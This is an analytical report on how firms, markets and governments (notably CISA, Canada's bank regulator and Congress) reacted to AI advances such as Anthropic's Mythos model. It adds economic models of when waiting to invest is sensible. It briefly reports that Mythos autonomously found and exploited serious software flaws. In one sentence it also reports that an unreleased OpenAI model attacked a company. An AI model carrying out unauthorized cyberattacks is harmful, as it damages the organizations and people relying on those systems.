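*Firm Data on AI* (Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues, 2026) surveyed nearly 6,000 senior executives in the United States, Britain, Germany and Australia. Nine in ten said AI had affected neither employment nor productivity at their firm over the past three years. More than two thirds of the executives used AI regularly, but average use was only 1.5 hours a week. Even if AI doubled what they got done in that time, they would gain the equivalent of 1.5 hours, less than 4% of a 40-hour week.

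The same executives expected AI to raise productivity at their firms by 1.4% and cut employment by 0.7% over the next three years. These expectations were modest, given the previous three years of dramatic news about AI.

### Security budgets

Company security departments had a more urgent reason to act than most other departments. In April 2026, Anthropic's Claude Mythos model showed that AI could find many serious flaws in widely used software. Attackers with a similar model would threaten nearly every company.

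Just before that, RH-ISAC, an association through which retail and hospitality companies share security warnings, published its yearly survey of security chiefs. More than half expected a bigger budget in 2026, mostly by 1% to 10%, and a third expected no change, according to Help Net Security's *CISOs grapple with AI demands within flat budgets*. Respondents named AI as their most frequent source of difficulty. Most also planned to spend more on AI projects, but many would do so by moving money from other security work. A security office may therefore reorganize its spending around AI without any change in its total budget.

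The same survey found a less gradual change in average security spending, which rose from 0.57% to 0.75% of revenue during 2025, an increase of almost a third. This may be because the mix of companies that answered changed between the two years, or because a few companies raised their spending sharply.

For its *2026 Cybersecurity Study* (2026), ISG, a research and advisory firm that sells help with security planning, interviewed 201 senior people at companies with more than 1,000 employees. They reported an average budget increase of 5% for 2026. Of the respondents, 58% called their budget insufficient for the risks from AI, although security managers have an interest in saying so. ISG does not say when it held the interviews.

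The only survey that clearly postdates the new models is by the consulting firm BCG, which questioned about 300 security leaders around the world. More than 80% were still raising their budgets into 2027. That is a larger share than the retail survey's "more than half", but the two groups differ in industry and country, so the gap may not reflect a response to Mythos. BCG also found that security spending had already grown by 12% in 2025, against an expected 7%, so much of the acceleration came before Mythos.

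Little of that money appears to have reached AI by the time of BCG's survey, in which only 23% of respondents monitored or logged what their AI agents did and 41% had a formal AI policy. Companies with more of these controls reported less damage from AI-related incidents, which may be because the controls work or because careful companies are more likely to adopt them. On an ordinary budget calendar, a company that heard about Mythos in April 2026 could first include it in an annual budget that autumn, so next year's surveys will be the first to show most of those decisions.

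### Companies that spent early

By contrast, the largest technology firms, Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Microsoft, together reported capital spending of roughly $150 billion in 2023, $250 billion in 2024 and more than $400 billion in 2025. The totals include warehouses and offices, but data centers account for most of the growth. Both annual increases were above 60%, which would count as a punctuation, or abrupt large change, in a government budget. These firms have to order chips, land and power years before they can use them, so they were betting on future demand rather than reacting to any one release.

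Demand for AI is growing more slowly outside the technology sector. AI spending by Ramp's customers rose 1.65% in October, which would come to about 22% over a year at that rate. One month is too little data for a reliable forecast, and data centers also serve consumers and the technology firms themselves. Still, if data center builders increase their investment by 60% a year while business customers increase their AI spending by 22%, either the customers are adopting AI too slowly or the builders are investing too early.

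AI developers are also heavy users of their own products. OpenAI reported in its *Research acceleration* series that its median researcher used $2,400 of AI a day in October 2026, at list prices. That is about $50,000 over 21 working days, roughly five times what the top 1% of Ramp's customers spend per employee in a month. OpenAI's researchers show how much AI a person can use when nobody has to approve the purchase. But they are a poor guide to what a hospital, for example, should spend, because OpenAI does not pay its own list prices and no other kind of employer has work better suited to the models.

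### Share prices

On January 27, 2025, Nvidia, the leading maker of AI chips, lost about 17% of its market value because investors had decided that the Chinese company DeepSeek could build strong models with far less computing power. DeepSeek had released the model that prompted the sell-off a week earlier. Share prices can react to news in seconds, but in this case they didn't react until enough people were paying attention.

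The investors who sold quickly in January 2025 also turned out to be wrong. They feared that technology companies would need fewer chips, but those companies raised their capital spending by more than 60% that year, and Nvidia's shares reached a new record in June. Managers who left their budgets alone in January did better than these investors.

AI shares fell sharply again in November 2026, the month Anthropic published its 41.3% score on the Remote Labor Index. Share prices reflect everything that might affect profits. Kharazian, for example, attributes the drop in the shares of Elon Musk's SpaceXAI to the Democratic victory in that month's elections. Epp found that markets change less abruptly than committees do, but even prices that adjust smoothly and quickly are a poor record of how investors judged one advance in AI.

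### Inertia, missing skills or weak returns

Most firms have thus spent little on AI, and later than the technology companies. Institutional friction is one explanation, but managers more often mention a lack of skills. In the British government survey, 67% of AI users and 78% of firms planning to use it cited limited skills or a poor understanding of what AI could do for them. Deloitte (2026), a consulting firm that sells help with such problems, also names skills as the biggest barrier and finds that 84% of companies have not redesigned jobs around AI. Yet when the ONS asked firms what had prevented or delayed their use of AI, 41% of those with ten or more employees named no barrier. Even in the size group that cited a lack of expertise most often, only about 18% did so.

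Missing skills are hard to separate from friction. A firm without experts has to work harder to learn whether a tool suits it, which raises what Jones and Baumgartner call the information costs of a response. A firm that says it lacks skills is therefore describing one way that organizations underreact.

If returns on AI are weak, spending little is a proportionate response rather than an underreaction. Of the British firms using AI, 24% reported lower costs, 9% higher costs and 64% no immediate financial effect. Among firms not using it, 65% said they had no clear business case or proven return. In the survey by McKinsey, which also has a stake in the answer, 37% of respondents credited AI with some increase in their organization's profits.

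But these returns come from older AI. The British interviews ended in April 2026, and the executives in Yotzov and colleagues' survey were looking back over three years, during most of which the models were much weaker. A firm that waits for proof of savings will always be judging older models. The British firms don't seem discouraged, since 65% of those using or planning to use AI expected to increase their AI budgets.

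Some of the change seems to have come from firms that had considered AI irrelevant to them. The share of British businesses holding that view fell from 51% to 38% in a year. Perhaps many had been wrong and were slow to notice, as the friction account predicts, while others may have been right in 2025 and changed their minds when the tools improved.

Spending on AI is distributed much as it would be if companies were responding sensibly. In the British survey, 61% of information and communication firms used AI, while the ONS found that only 13% of construction firms did. Engineering teams account for 72% of the AI spending that Ramp can assign to a department, and AI agents have been most useful for coding. But the young software companies that spend the most also have the fewest people who can refuse a purchase, so they could be spending heavily because AI is useful to them, because purchases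 are easy to approve, or both. A fairer comparison would be between programmers at a start-up and those at a large bank, who do similar work but need many more signatures for a purchase.

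## What did governments do after the Claude Mythos model of April 2026?

Governments date their budget proposals, bills and orders, so an outsider can follow their reaction to a single jump in AI capability almost step by step, whereas surveys of companies can't show how any one company reacted. A good case is Claude Mythos Preview, the AI model that Anthropic announced on April 7, 2026. The U.S. Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) had the most obvious reason to respond, because it protects federal networks and helps the operators of power grids, water systems and other essential services protect theirs.

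### What Anthropic disclosed

According to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), Mythos Preview took a few weeks to find thousands of flaws that the software's developers didn't know about, including some in every major operating system and web browser. It found nearly all of them without human guidance, and it also wrote many programs to exploit them.

One flaw had gone undetected for 27 years in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, and it let an attacker crash any machine running it just by connecting to it. Another had gone undetected for 16 years in FFmpeg, a widely used video program, in a line of code that automated tests had run five million times. In the Linux kernel, the core of the operating system on most of the world's servers, the model combined several flaws to let an ordinary user take complete control of a machine.

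Anthropic withheld the model from the public. It gave access to 11 partners, including Apple, Google, Microsoft and the bank JPMorganChase, and to more than 40 other organizations that build or maintain important software, so they could fix flaws before attackers found them. It also promised up to $100 million in usage credits and gave $4 million to groups that maintain open-source software. The credits, which cover use of Anthropic's own product, let the partners start work without waiting for a budget.

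The evidence that the model was powerful was sound, although Anthropic had a commercial interest in describing it that way. Developers had already fixed the flaws in the three examples, and the British AI Security Institute's tests put the model well above the trend the institute had measured until then. It was less clear how soon attackers would have a similar model, or how much a government agency could do about it, since software companies write most of the fixes.

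The table lists the main steps that governments took next and sorts them by kind.

| Date in 2026 | Days after the disclosure | Step | Kind |
|---|---|---|---|
| April 29 | 22 | Canada's bank regulator emails a warning to banks and insurers | Statement |
| June 2 | 56 | President Trump signs an order on AI and cyber defense | Statement, or a rule where agencies comply |
| June 11 | 65 | A House committee approves a smaller budget for CISA | Money, proposed |
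| June 24 | 78 | The White House asks for emergency money, mostly for defense | Money, requested |
| July 29 | 113 | News breaks that Republicans want to restore CISA's funding | Statement |
| August 20 | 135 | Democrats ask Congress's auditor to examine CISA's staff cuts | Attention |
| September 1 | 147 | Congress considers a stopgap to fund agencies until December 11 | Money, near last year's level |
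| November 12 | 219 | A Senate committee publishes its budget bill for Homeland Security | Money, proposed |
| December 8 | 245 | A House committee proposes extending the stopgap to March 2027 | Money, near last year's level |

Of the budget bills in the table, only the September stopgap had become law by December 8.

### A cut proposed four days earlier

The White House had published its budget proposal for 2027 on April 3, the Friday before Anthropic's announcement. It would cut CISA by $707 million, according to CyberScoop's *Trump budget proposal would cut hundreds of millions more from CISA* (2026), but another document in the same budget implied a cut of $361 million. *U.S. Administration Proposes $707 Million Cut in CISA Programs*, from AFCEA, an association for military communications specialists, puts the net cut at just over $385 million, which would leave CISA with $2.49 billion.

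The figures probably differ because they cover different things. The $361 million matches the proposed fall in CISA's main operating account, from $2.38 billion to $2.02 billion. The $385 million covers the whole agency and allows for transfers, such as the proposed move into CISA of an office that deals with weapons of mass destruction. The starting point was also uncertain because Congress had not passed a 2026 budget for the Department of Homeland Security, CISA's parent, when the White House wrote the proposal. Officials instead measured from the yearly amount implied by an expired stopgap funding law, about $2.87 billion. On that base, $385 million is a cut of 13% and $707 million a cut of 25%.

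The proposal would also remove 867 of CISA's 3,732 positions. Nearly 1,000 employees, about a third of the workforce, had already left since the start of the second Trump administration (Greig, 2026, *Lawmakers call for investigation into impact of CISA staffing cuts*).

The cuts to CISA were unrelated to AI. In 2020 the agency's director, Chris Krebs, called that year's presidential election the most secure in American history, and Trump has disputed this ever since. Axios' *Trump hobbled top cyber agency just as AI learned to hack* cites a source familiar with the president's thinking, who said that Trump associates CISA with Krebs's statement and not with chemical plants or telephone networks. The administration also wanted to give the White House's national cyber director more influence and to hand some programs to states and cities.

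CyberScoop found that the White House's next budget proposal reused wording from its 2026 proposal, including promises to close offices that CISA had already closed. Budget writers who start from last year's document can easily carry over its arguments along with its figures, so the later proposal is not evidence of how the White House judged Mythos.

### Who could use the model

A security agency could respond to Mythos with little effort by using it to look for flaws in its own systems. CISA still had no access to the model later in April, according to Axios' *Scoop*, although Anthropic had briefed the agency on what it could do. The National Security Agency, which spies on foreign communications and protects military networks, was already using it, even though the Defense Department had declared Anthropic a risk to its supply chain. The Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and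 Innovation was reportedly testing it too. The Treasury was negotiating for access, as was the national cyber director on behalf of civilian agencies generally.

CISA may have lacked access to Mythos because it had too few people to request and use it. Its chief AI officer had left in 2025 and the agency never named a replacement. It had no permanent director, and its acting director, Nick Andersen, told lawmakers in April 2026 that its resources were "more limited than I would like." This fits Epp and Baumgartner's finding that governments respond less smoothly where they have less capacity to make sense of a problem. But Anthropic chose who received the model, and Axios could not establish whether the turmoil at CISA had delayed the agency's request.

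Andersen joined the White House's early calls with technology companies about Mythos and similar models. The calls show that senior officials were paying attention within weeks, but one of Axios' sources said that CISA had little influence on the response that followed. On October 6, Anthropic gave qualifying security professionals wider access to its most capable models, in three tiers.

### Canada's private warning

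On April 29, Canada's bank regulator, the Office of the Superintendent of Financial Institutions, emailed the technology, security and risk chiefs of the country's banks and insurers to warn that models such as Mythos "significantly compress the timeframe for effective risk mitigation" (Stanciuc, 2026, *Canada’s banking regulator named Claude Mythos in a warning to banks*). In other words, banks would have less time to fix a flaw before somebody exploited it.

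The public learned of the email only in July, after Reuters obtained a partly redacted copy through an access-to-information request (Balu, 2026, *Canada Regulator Warns Banks About Cyber Risks of Anthropic's Claude Mythos*). After Reuters sent questions, the regulator published a bulletin on generative AI and AI agents on July 13. A researcher who counted only public documents would date Canada's reaction to 97 days after Anthropic's announcement, although the banks had heard from their regulator after 22 days. Bank executives had also met regulators in early April to discuss Mythos.

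The email drew on existing guidance and described sound practices, so it apparently did not create a new rule. That may have been enough from this regulator, since the banks own the systems at risk and control the security budgets. A better measure of Canada's response would be whether the banks then fixed flaws faster or hired more security staff.

### Orders without a budget line

On June 2, President Trump signed an executive order that directed federal agencies to adopt AI quickly and strengthen their cyber defenses. Three days later, National Security Presidential Memorandum 11 directed the military and intelligence agencies to speed up their own adoption of AI.

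The administration had postponed signing an earlier version of an AI security order. Under that draft, CISA, the National Security Agency and the White House would have helped the Treasury set up a clearinghouse for software flaws and their fixes. Until then, CISA had played the central role in warning about such flaws. If the administration meant to respond to Mythos through the Treasury, CISA's budget would reflect only part of the response.

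The first chance to fund the June directives came on June 24, when the White House asked Congress for $87.6 billion in emergency funds, including $67.1 billion for defense. According to *The Pentagon’s AI Strategy Has a Funding Problem* (Lackey, 2026), the request had no dedicated money for the AI software that the directives called for. The closest item was $5.1 billion for "cybersecurity and autonomy," with no detail about what it would buy.

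The missing line matters, Lackey explains, because military commands mostly buy this software from their operations and maintenance accounts, which also pay for training and repairs. The war with Iran that began on February 28 had drained those accounts, and by May the Navy was cutting exercises and flight hours. A commander who wanted to follow the president's directive would have had to take the money from pilot training or ship maintenance. The Pentagon has a separate appropriation for software, but it is still a limited trial.

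Lackey works for Onebrief, which sells AI planning software to the military, as the article discloses. Lackey also acknowledges that emergency requests seldom label money so narrowly, so some of the $5.1 billion could go to AI. Lackey's argument is strongest on how the military pays for software, because that point doesn't depend on how the money is labeled. Officials used the emergency request mainly for a war, which was the more pressing problem.

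Agencies can also leave their authority unused. In 2022 the Pentagon chose an office to oversee its responsible use of AI. *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department’s ambitions* (Oliverio, 2026) reports that the office had filled three of its 10 authorized positions by February 2026, according to the Government Accountability Office, Congress's auditor. The shortage predates Mythos, but it was part of the Pentagon's starting position when the June memorandum required faster adoption and listed assurance and accountability among its four pillars.

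Contract totals can mislead in a similar way. Researchers writing for the Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank, reported in 2024 that the potential value of federal AI contracts had risen almost thirteenfold in the year to August 2023, from about $355 million to about $4.6 billion. Potential value is the most that agencies could spend if they used every option in their contracts. The money they had committed rose only 2.6 times, from about $261 million to $675 million. These figures predate Mythos, but they cover the months after ChatGPT appeared, when a burst of spending was likely.

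### What Congress did with CISA's budget

House Republicans published their 2027 Homeland Security bill on June 4, more than eight weeks after Anthropic's announcement. The bill would give CISA $2.4 billion (CyberScoop, *Hill Dems hammer GOP for $250M CISA budget cut*). Democrats on the House Appropriations Committee calculated that this was a cut of more than $250 million (*Republican 2027 Homeland Security Funding Bill Falls Short*, 2026). The full committee approved the bill 34 to 27 on June 11.

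A year earlier, before Mythos, the White House had asked to cut CISA's budget by $495 million, or 16%, and the same subcommittee approved a 4.6% cut, according to MeriTalk's *House Panel Softens CISA Budget Cut*. If the Democrats' figure is right, the 2027 cut was about 9%, roughly twice as deep. The Republicans also redirected $100 million from earlier appropriations to CISA's core work, according to the House Appropriations Committee's *Committee Approves FY27 Homeland Security Appropriations Act* (2026). If that money comes on top of the $2.4 billion, the cut shrinks to about 6%, still deeper than the year before.

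The bill included $31 million to hire people for critical positions, and its sponsors named China as the threat. Andersen had already told staff that CISA planned to hire more than 300 people. Federal News Network reported that plan in March, so it can hardly have been a response to Mythos, which Anthropic announced in April, though Axios took it as a possible reversal. Hiring 300 people would replace less than a third of those who had left, and if the $31 million is meant to pay for them, it comes to about $103,000 each.

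Some Republicans changed their position on funding CISA in late July, after an unreleased OpenAI model attacked a company. Politico reported on July 29 that Republicans in Congress were moving to restore the agency's money and staff, according to Raw Story's *GOP rushes to save election security agency gutted by Trump* (2026). They included Andy Ogles and Morgan Luttrell, who had earlier voted against funding the agency. The head of Homeland Security, Markwayne Mullin, said the department planned to rebuild CISA over the next year.

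These were only statements, and the administration's proposal to cut hundreds more positions was still pending. In an August letter, House Democrats pointed to the contradiction and asked the Government Accountability Office to examine the effects of the staff cuts. The office had not yet decided whether to do so.

Congress then postponed the decision. Its September stopgap bill funded agencies until December 11 and extended until the same date the law that encourages companies to share information about cyberattacks (DiMolfetta, 2026, *Stopgap funding bill temporarily extends key cyber info-sharing law*). The bill also continued the National Cybersecurity Protection System, which guards federal networks and for which the White House had proposed no money in 2027.

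Democrats won both houses of Congress in November, and the lawmakers in line to lead the two homeland security committees promised to rebuild CISA, according to *What Democratic control of Congress means for cybersecurity* (Starks, 2026). Bennie Thompson, in line to lead the House committee, wanted to speed up hiring and renew cybersecurity grants for states and cities. The Senate Appropriations Committee (2026) published its own Homeland Security bill on November 12. *House Dems foreshadow an aggressive tone on AI, regulation* (Johnson, 2026) reports that by December 2, House Democrats were also signaling that they would investigate and regulate AI companies.

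On December 8, the House Appropriations Committee released a package with full-year money for Congress, military construction and veterans (*Committee Releases Bipartisan Measure to Keep Government Open*, 2026). The U.S. House of Representatives' *Amendment to the Senate Amendment to H.R. 1520* (2026) would keep most other agencies, including Homeland Security, on the stopgap until March 19, 2027. If it passes, CISA will by then have gone almost half of its 2027 budget year without a 2027 budget.

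In the meantime CISA may have moved money toward AI threats within its total, as many company security offices planned to do.

### Britain paid earlier

When Mythos arrived, Britain already employed people who could measure how far it exceeded earlier models. On April 24, 2023, less than five months after OpenAI released ChatGPT, the government had announced an initial £100 million for a taskforce on the most capable models. The taskforce hired AI researchers that year, and in November the government turned it into what is now the AI Security Institute.

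The sum was less than 0.01% of British public spending, which probably made it easy to approve. The taskforce was also new, so nobody had to take the money from an existing program or argue over last year's allocation. This resembles a partial response in the threshold model.

The United States set up a similar institute in 2023, and it became the Commerce Department center that reportedly tested Mythos in April. So both governments had funded people who could judge a new model's capabilities before Mythos appeared. Officials can learn from a test that hospitals and water companies have less time to fix their software, but the fixes need separate funding, and the British institute's early funding doesn't show whether Britain provided that money any faster.

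### Inertia or politics?

CISA lost about a third of its workforce in little more than a year, before anyone outside Anthropic and its partners knew much about Mythos. The loss had a political cause, and institutional friction alone would have left the agency's budget and staff close to where they were.

Friction explains more of what happened afterward. Restoring CISA's funding for 2027 takes a bill that both chambers pass and the president signs, and after eight months Congress had produced two committee bills and a stopgap. But friction has also delayed cuts, which made less sense after April than before. The stopgap holds CISA near last year's level, so the House committee's cut has not taken effect either. Similarly, in the 2026 budget year, the White House proposed about $2.4 billion for CISA, while the stopgap implied about $2.87 billion.

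The timing of the Republicans' change of position looks like indicator lock on past attacks. Researchers had shown in April that AI could find and exploit flaws in almost any system, but these lawmakers spoke up for CISA only after a model had attacked a company.

Another explanation is that Republican lawmakers may have understood the danger in April but judged it too politically risky to say so. They had largely avoided CISA and AI security, partly so as not to anger or embarrass the administration, according to Geller (2026), in *What to expect from Democrats' cybersecurity agenda in Congress*. The attack would then have made it safer to disagree with the president, and the midterm elections, three months away, gave them a further reason to look strong on security. One incident isn't enough to show which explanation is right, but the difference matters because better information would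 help lawmakers who hadn't noticed the danger and do little for those who had noticed and kept quiet.

Nobody knows what CISA budget would have been proportionate, but the direction in which officials' plans moved is some evidence of whether the United States underreacted. If an official thought in March that CISA should have $2.5 billion, that figure should have risen in April, provided that Mythos made attacks more likely and that CISA does anything useful against them. The White House's proposal to cut the agency was still standing in August, and the House committee approved a deeper cut than the year before. This could be a proportionate response only if CISA's work was no more valuable after Mythos than before.

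Experts had questioned how well CISA protected essential services even before the cuts, according to Axios. The software companies with access to Mythos were better placed than CISA was to fix their own code. The administration also preferred to work through the Treasury, the White House and the National Security Agency, whose budget is classified. So the evidence for underreaction is fairly strong for CISA and much weaker for the federal government as a whole.

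The 2028 budget, due around February 2027, is the first presidential budget that officials could prepare entirely after the Mythos announcement. By then Democrats will control Congress, with committee leaders who promised before taking office to reverse the cuts. If CISA's funding rises, the election will be at least as good an explanation as the model.

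## When is a slow response the right one?

An organization that leaves its budget alone after a capability jump may have decided that it will know more in a year and lose little by waiting. Economists have studied such decisions since around 1980, mostly for factories and machinery, and found that waiting can be very valuable when a buyer can't get the money back. Some apparent underreaction may therefore be sound.

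### The value of waiting

Bernanke (1980), in *Irreversibility, Uncertainty, and Cyclical Investment*, studied an investor who can commit to an irreversible project now or wait a period, while new information about its returns keeps arriving. Waiting may reveal that the project would be a mistake, but it also means losing output or paying more to build. The investor should commit now only if the cost of delay exceeds the chance that the next period's news will reveal a mistake, multiplied by the size of that mistake.

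The same reasoning gives a simple rule for responding to AI news. Let p be the chance that the news is as important as it looks, K the unrecoverable cost of acting, and d the extra loss from acting one period late. Acting brings a benefit B if the news is important and nothing if it isn't. Assume that waiting one period reveals whether the news is important, and that acting late is still worthwhile if it is, so B is greater than K + d.

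An organization that acts now spends K whatever happens, and can expect to gain pB − K. If it waits, it acts only when the news turns out to be important, and can expect to gain p(B − K − d). Acting now is better when

pB − K > p(B − K − d)

which simplifies to

p > K / (K + d)

When K is $10 million and a delay would cost $2 million, the organization should act now only if it is more than 83% sure that the news matters. If a delay would cost $10 million, the threshold falls to 50%. Some humanitarian aid programs use a similar rule to decide when a flood forecast justifies spending. The invented figures below show how much the threshold can vary within one organization.

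| Action | K, in $ millions | d, in $ millions | Act now if p exceeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Buy AI licenses for a year | 1 | 2 | 33% |
| Rebuild customer service around AI, while rivals wait | 10 | 2 | 83% |
| Rebuild customer service around AI, while rivals move | 10 | 10 | 50% |
| Repair software that attackers may soon exploit | 10 | 90 | 10% |

The rule does not depend on the benefit B. As Bernanke points out, it can be right to defer an investment with an enormous expected profit and to make one with a small expected profit immediately. In practice, though, a larger benefit usually raises the cost of delay. If a $10 million project would bring in $1 billion evenly over ten years, and a year's delay would lose one year of that income, d is $100 million and the threshold falls to 9%.

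Bernanke also found that only the chance of bad news makes waiting valuable, because an investor who gets good news is glad to have committed. This holds even for investors who enjoy risk. For an organization deciding whether to commit to AI, evidence that the worst failures have become rarer is therefore more useful than evidence that the best results have improved.

Robert McDonald and Daniel Siegel studied projects whose costs and benefits both keep changing unpredictably. In *The Value of Waiting to Invest* (1982), they found that under reasonable assumptions it can be best to wait until the benefits are twice the cost. Avinash Dixit and Robert Pindyck give a simpler version in their 1994 textbook, *Investment under Uncertainty*, in which the cost is fixed and the investor should commit once the project's value reaches β/(β − 1) times the cost. If the yearly income lost by waiting, as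 a share of the project's value, equals the interest rate r, then

β = ½ + √(¼ + 2r/σ²)

where σ measures how much the project's value fluctuates in a year. With r at 4% and σ at 20%, β is 2 and the project must be worth twice its cost. With σ at 40%, it must be worth 3.7 times its cost. A company that turns down an AI project worth $15 million at a cost of $10 million could therefore be acting sensibly.

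### Conditions for waiting to pay

The case for waiting depends on learning something in the meantime. If a year's delay has only a probability q of settling the question, and the organization would act at the end of the year if it were still unsettled, the threshold becomes qK/(qK + d). With a K of 10 and a d of 2, the threshold falls from 83% when the year is certain to settle the question to 71% when q is one half, and to 33% when q is one tenth. Bernanke argues more generally that uncertainty gives no reason to wait if it won't shrink soon.

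In one of Bernanke's examples, an investor learns by adding marbles to an urn, and the share of white marbles is the investor's estimate of the chance of success. An investor with three white marbles and one black puts the chance at 75%, and one more black marble would lower it to 60%. An investor with 75 white and 25 black has the same estimate, but one more black marble would lower it only to 74%. The investor with four marbles has more to learn and should commit less money for now. So a company that is new to AI has good reason to spend less than an experienced one, even if they agree about what AI can do.

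In that example, though, a new marble arrives every period whether or not the investor does anything. A company can learn from the news that AI models have improved, but it usually has to try a model on its own invoices to find out whether the model can process them, so if it does nothing, it may know no more about that next year.

Bernanke assumed that a project never gets cheaper, but the token prices paid by Ramp's customers have fallen. If waiting a year cut the project's cost, K, from $10 million to $8 million, the saving would cancel a $2 million delay loss, and the organization should wait unless it were certain the project would pay off. But much of the cost of adopting AI is staff time, which doesn't get cheaper in the same way.

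The loss from delay may also fall on people outside the organization. If an agency responds late to a new kind of cyberattack, hospitals and water companies suffer most of the damage. The agency's own accounts would show a small d, so its budget office could think waiting was right even though everyone the agency protects thought it was wrong.

### Why sensible organizations change in lumps

Some changes cost about the same whether they are large or small. Suppose a clinic's records software falls one step further behind the best available every year. Being k steps behind wastes k² thousand dollars of staff time a year, and replacing the software costs $600,000 however far behind it is. Replacing it every year would cost $600,000 a year. Replacing it every ten years would waste $285,000 of staff time over the decade, for an average total cost of $88,500 a year, and no other interval is cheaper.

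The clinic's record would show nine years without a change and then a large one. The kurtosis of its yearly changes would be about 8, compared with 3 for a normal distribution, even though its managers had weighed every cost correctly. A punctuated record therefore doesn't prove that anyone made an error. The statistical objections to the budget findings also support this conclusion.

Bernanke describes a second way in which sensible decisions can bunch together. In his example, an economy imports energy, and foreign producers unexpectedly form a cartel. Nobody knows how long it will last. Investors can build machines that use a lot of energy or machines that save it, but can't convert one into the other. Investment can collapse even though both kinds of machine look better than holding on to the money. It recovers as the cartel's future becomes clearer, so one surprise can produce a slump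 and then a boom without anyone misjudging the evidence.

This account and the friction account predict the burst at different times. If organizations were waiting for information, their spending should jump soon after news that settles the question. In the threshold model, a backlog can push spending over the threshold in a quarter when nothing unusual happens. The dates of spending could therefore help researchers tell the two accounts apart, if they know which news settled which question.

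Fixed costs also justify less delay than they seem to. The clinic should replace its software once it is ten steps behind. If a capability jump put it 15 steps behind overnight, it would be wasting $225,000 a year and should replace the software right away. As in the threshold model, a large jump that clearly bears on an organization's work should usually prompt a response.

### Acting too soon

The political scientist Moshe Maor defined policy overreaction in 2012 as policy that imposes costs on society without offsetting benefits. Maor (2019) argues in *Deliberate disproportionate policy response* that governments sometimes choose to overreact or underreact, though scholars have usually treated both as mistakes. A minister might ban an AI tool after a scandal because a ban looks decisive, even knowing that a warning would be enough. Better information about AI would not change that decision.

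The US government overreacted to swine flu in 1976. That February, the virus infected soldiers at Fort Dix, an army base in New Jersey, and killed one of them. President Ford soon announced a plan to vaccinate the whole American population. The virus did not spread beyond the base, but more than 40 million people had received the vaccine by December, when officials stopped the program after reports that the vaccine might cause a rare form of paralysis.

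The government later asked Richard Neustadt and Harvey Fineberg to review the decision. They criticized officials for deciding more than they needed to at the time and for making no plan to reconsider. Manufacturing the vaccine took months, so delaying it would have been dangerous, but officials could have stored the vaccine and waited for signs that the virus was spreading before giving it to anyone.

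Commonwealth Bank, Australia's largest bank, made a similar mistake with AI on a much smaller scale. In July 2025 it announced it would cut 45 customer service jobs because of a new AI voice bot, which it said had reduced calls by 2,000 a week. The Finance Sector Union replied that calls were rising and that the bank was offering overtime and asking team leaders to answer phones. In August the bank reversed the cuts and apologized, admitting that its assessment had overlooked relevant facts.

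The bank could have switched off the bot at any time, but dismissing experienced staff was harder to undo. If each job cost A$100,000 a year, keeping all 45 people for three more months to see whether calls fell would have cost about A$1.1 million. Even a bank fairly confident in its bot might have paid that.

In *The Federal Government Is Rushing Toward AI*, Dudley (2026) worries that US federal agencies are repeating mistakes they made with cloud computing. The article appeared the day before Anthropic announced Mythos, so the same government can be criticized for buying AI too quickly and defending against it too slowly.

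### The argument that AI is a normal technology

The best-known case for expecting slow change is the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), an essay by the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor. They compare AI to electricity and the internet, which transformed society over decades. Researchers invent a method, companies turn it into products, people and organizations learn to use them, and finally institutions and laws adapt. Each stage has its own speed limit, so faster invention doesn't necessarily speed up the later stages.

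*AI as Normal Technology*, Narayanan's slides for a World Bank conference, gives the example of factory electrification. Many owners at first replaced one large steam engine with one large electric motor and gained little. The big improvements came when they rebuilt factories around many small motors, but it often made sense to wait until the old building and machinery wore out.

In a follow-up essay, *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor (2025) distinguish between giving people access to a technology and having them use it. Almost a year after ChatGPT first offered models that reason at length before answering, fewer than 1% of its users used them on any given day. The share of doctors who asked a chatbot for a second opinion on a diagnosis rose only from 11% in 2023 to 12% in 2024.

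Narayanan (2026) explains in *What will be left for us to work on?*, a keynote at a machine learning conference, that an accuracy of 70% can mean two different things. An agent may always succeed on 70% of tasks and always fail on the rest, in which case a company can give it only the tasks it handles well. Or it may fail unpredictably on any task 30% of the time, in which case somebody has to check everything. Narayanan's team measured agents' reliability by how consistent they were, how well they coped with small changes, whether they recognized their own mistakes, and whether their failures were recoverable. Over about 24 months of model releases, accuracy rose dramatically, but reliability rose by only five to ten percentage points.

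Narayanan also argues that AI speeds up only part of most jobs. In software engineering, writing and debugging code was perhaps a third of the work, and the rest was deciding what to build, testing it and taking responsibility for the result. If AI made the coding ten times as fast and changed nothing else, the whole job would take 30% less time, raising output by about 43%.

The reliability findings support waiting under Bernanke's model because they concern the bad outcomes a buyer most needs to learn about. But they are already somewhat dated, since the jump to 41.3% on the Remote Labor Index came four months after the keynote. That score reflects some of what a buyer needs to know, although it doesn't show how consistently an agent succeeds.

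Narayanan and Kapoor say that a new breakthrough shouldn't make anyone doubt their view, since they expect slow effects however fast AI improves. That is reasonable as a claim about the whole economy but goes too far as a guide for one organization, because a breakthrough may remove the obstacle that was holding that organization back. They partly address this with a plan to turn their system for testing agents into an early warning of when AI becomes capable enough to transform particular fields. They also acknowledge that they could be wrong, and think this more likely if AI systems begin to improve themselves.

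The blogger theahura (2026), replying to Narayanan and Kapoor in *AI is not a normal technology*, thinks the dispute comes down to whether AI will eventually do everything humans can, and sees no reason why it wouldn't, since companies can pay people to record themselves doing a task and train the next model on the recordings. A 2026 LessWrong post, *ai is not normal technology*, accepts that AI spreads slowly in fields where mistakes are dangerous, but objects that Narayanan and Kapoor use this to play down AI's overall impact.

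Others find the evidence of ordinary adoption convincing. In *GenAI as Normal Technology Adoption* (2026), from the newsletter How to Think About Technology, Lee Vinsel describes the adoption of generative AI as so normal that it is boring.

For a budget, the more important disagreement is about how quickly change would come. *The Crazy AI People Are Directionally Correct* (Williams, 2026) describes the view that AI will soon automate its own development, quickly surpass humans at nearly every mental task and then transform the world within years. Williams thinks this view should not be dismissed, because many well-informed people take it seriously. If it is correct, an organization that waits may act too late to benefit. Waiting then has no value, so the rule becomes p > K/B, and even a small chance can justify preparation that costs little compared with what it would save.

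That argument can also justify almost any expense if someone makes B large enough. O'Shaughnessy (2023), in *How Hype Over AI Superintelligence Could Lead Policy Astray*, warned that speculative fears could divert limited attention from existing harms and support costly policies, such as requiring a license to train an advanced model. O'Shaughnessy also doubted that the rapid progress of the time would continue, but it continued. Although the warning about cost still applies, the mistaken forecast shows that a policy of waiting also depends on a prediction and needs to be revisited when that prediction fails.

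### Telling prudence from inertia

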